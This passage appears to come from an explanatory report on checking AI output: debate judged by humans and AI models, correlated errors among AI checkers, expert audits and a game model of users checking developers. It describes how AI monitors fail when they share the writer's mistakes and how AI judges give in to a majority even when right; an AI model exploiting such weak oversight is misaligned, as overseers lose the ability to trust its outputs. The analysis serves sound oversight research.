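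Developers might get more accurate results from such judgments by combining them or by relying only on the confident ones. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgments into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further gain. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments in the same pool, so a developer could keep the confident ones and send the rest to experts. In the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, people were often confident and wrong, although they hadn't yet heard both sides when they rated their confidence.

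Earlier studies of debate conflict, and Carro and colleagues' review of them suggests that the results depend on whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. Debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they didn't consistently do better with debate than on their own. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which found that debate helped, gave its debaters reference sources to cite and let the human judges question the debaters. Debate therefore seems to work best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and can show it, so on the ballot deadline, a link to the official calendar would help more than three rounds of argument.

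AI judges gained less from debate. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that was not quite significant), and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues chose judges weaker than the debaters, and newer models may do better. But the results are a reason not to replace human judges with cheap AI ones on the assumption that debate helps both.

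### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

An AI checker is most useful when it fails on different questions from the AI that wrote the answers. Suppose an AI makes 200 errors in 1,000 answers. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves 20. If the checker instead shares 80 of the 200 errors and catches 90% of the other 120, it approves 92 wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or underlying design. The overlap is also larger between more accurate models, even though the measure counts only questions that both got wrong. The best available model may therefore share more errors with the model that wrote the content it is checking.

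Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At the same correlation, 100 judges would provide only about as much information as 4.6 independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored errors that the judges shared.

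Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a specialised judging model and found that the ordinary models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors. The study can't establish whether the cause is shared training, overly literal reading or something else, and some of the apparent errors may be cases where the human raters disagreed.

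In Carro and colleagues' experiments, shared views also made discussion between AI judges less effective. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. Lone dissenters gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Discussion improved accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven different models, but not in panels of seven copies of one model. Members of the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

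Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on their agreement. A random expert audit could supply that set and also correct the judge's error count. In an invented example, an AI judge marks 12% of all answers as wrong. Experts audit 200 of them at random and find that the judge passed 17 answers they reject and rejected three they accept. The judge therefore undercounted errors by 14 in 200, or seven percentage points, so the corrected error rate is 19%. The margin of error is about 4.3 percentage points, and experts working without the AI would need to audit roughly 340 answers to match it.

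### Who pays for checking?

Checking takes time or money, and many of its benefits go to people who didn't check. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem in which users deal repeatedly with AI developers. Developers can pay extra to make a safe product or save the money and risk a penalty. Users can always use the product, never use it, or check each time and stop if it proves unsafe. Under two more strategies, users check less often after a run of good or bad experiences. The paper defines trust as this reduced checking. Over time, users and developers copy whichever strategies earn the most.

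In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 per round from each user, safety costs 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. From a user who never checks, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round and an unsafe one 3.9. A user who checks abandons the unsafe product after the first of ten rounds, so the unsafe developer averages 0.39 per round. If every user either always checks or never does, safety is more profitable as long as more than about 11% of them check, which also protects the users who don't. But once developers are safe, checking only lowers a user's payoff, so fewer users check until unsafe products are more profitable again.

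In the simulations, developers become safe and stay safe when the cost of checking is low. At a cost of 0.5 per check, the population cycles between safe and unsafe periods. At a cost of 1, users mostly stop checking, developers exploit them, and users abandon the product.

Three outcomes can last in the model: safe products that people use, unsafe products that people use because they are still worth having, and unsafe products that nobody uses. Bashir and colleagues conclude that the first outcome requires a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checking that is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. Their equations require slightly less. Once everyone has reached the safe outcome, a large enough penalty keeps them there even if no user checks, and easier checking mainly affects whether they reach it.

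The model treats all users as having the same needs and abilities, and represents regulators only by the size of the penalty. It also treats safety as a choice, though developers make many factual errors unintentionally. Finally, it assumes that a check always exposes an unsafe product, which is doubtful for readers of AI answers. If each check had only a 5% chance of exposing the problem, an unsafe developer would keep a checking user for about eight rounds out of ten. More than half of users would then have to check to make safety more profitable, instead of 11%.

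Shared audits could make checking cheaper and more reliable. If experts charged a hypothetical $50 per answer, an audit of 200 answers would cost $10,000, or one cent for each of a million users. Each user would still be tempted to let the others pay. The developer could pay instead, but an auditor would have a reason to be lenient if the developer could choose and replace them.
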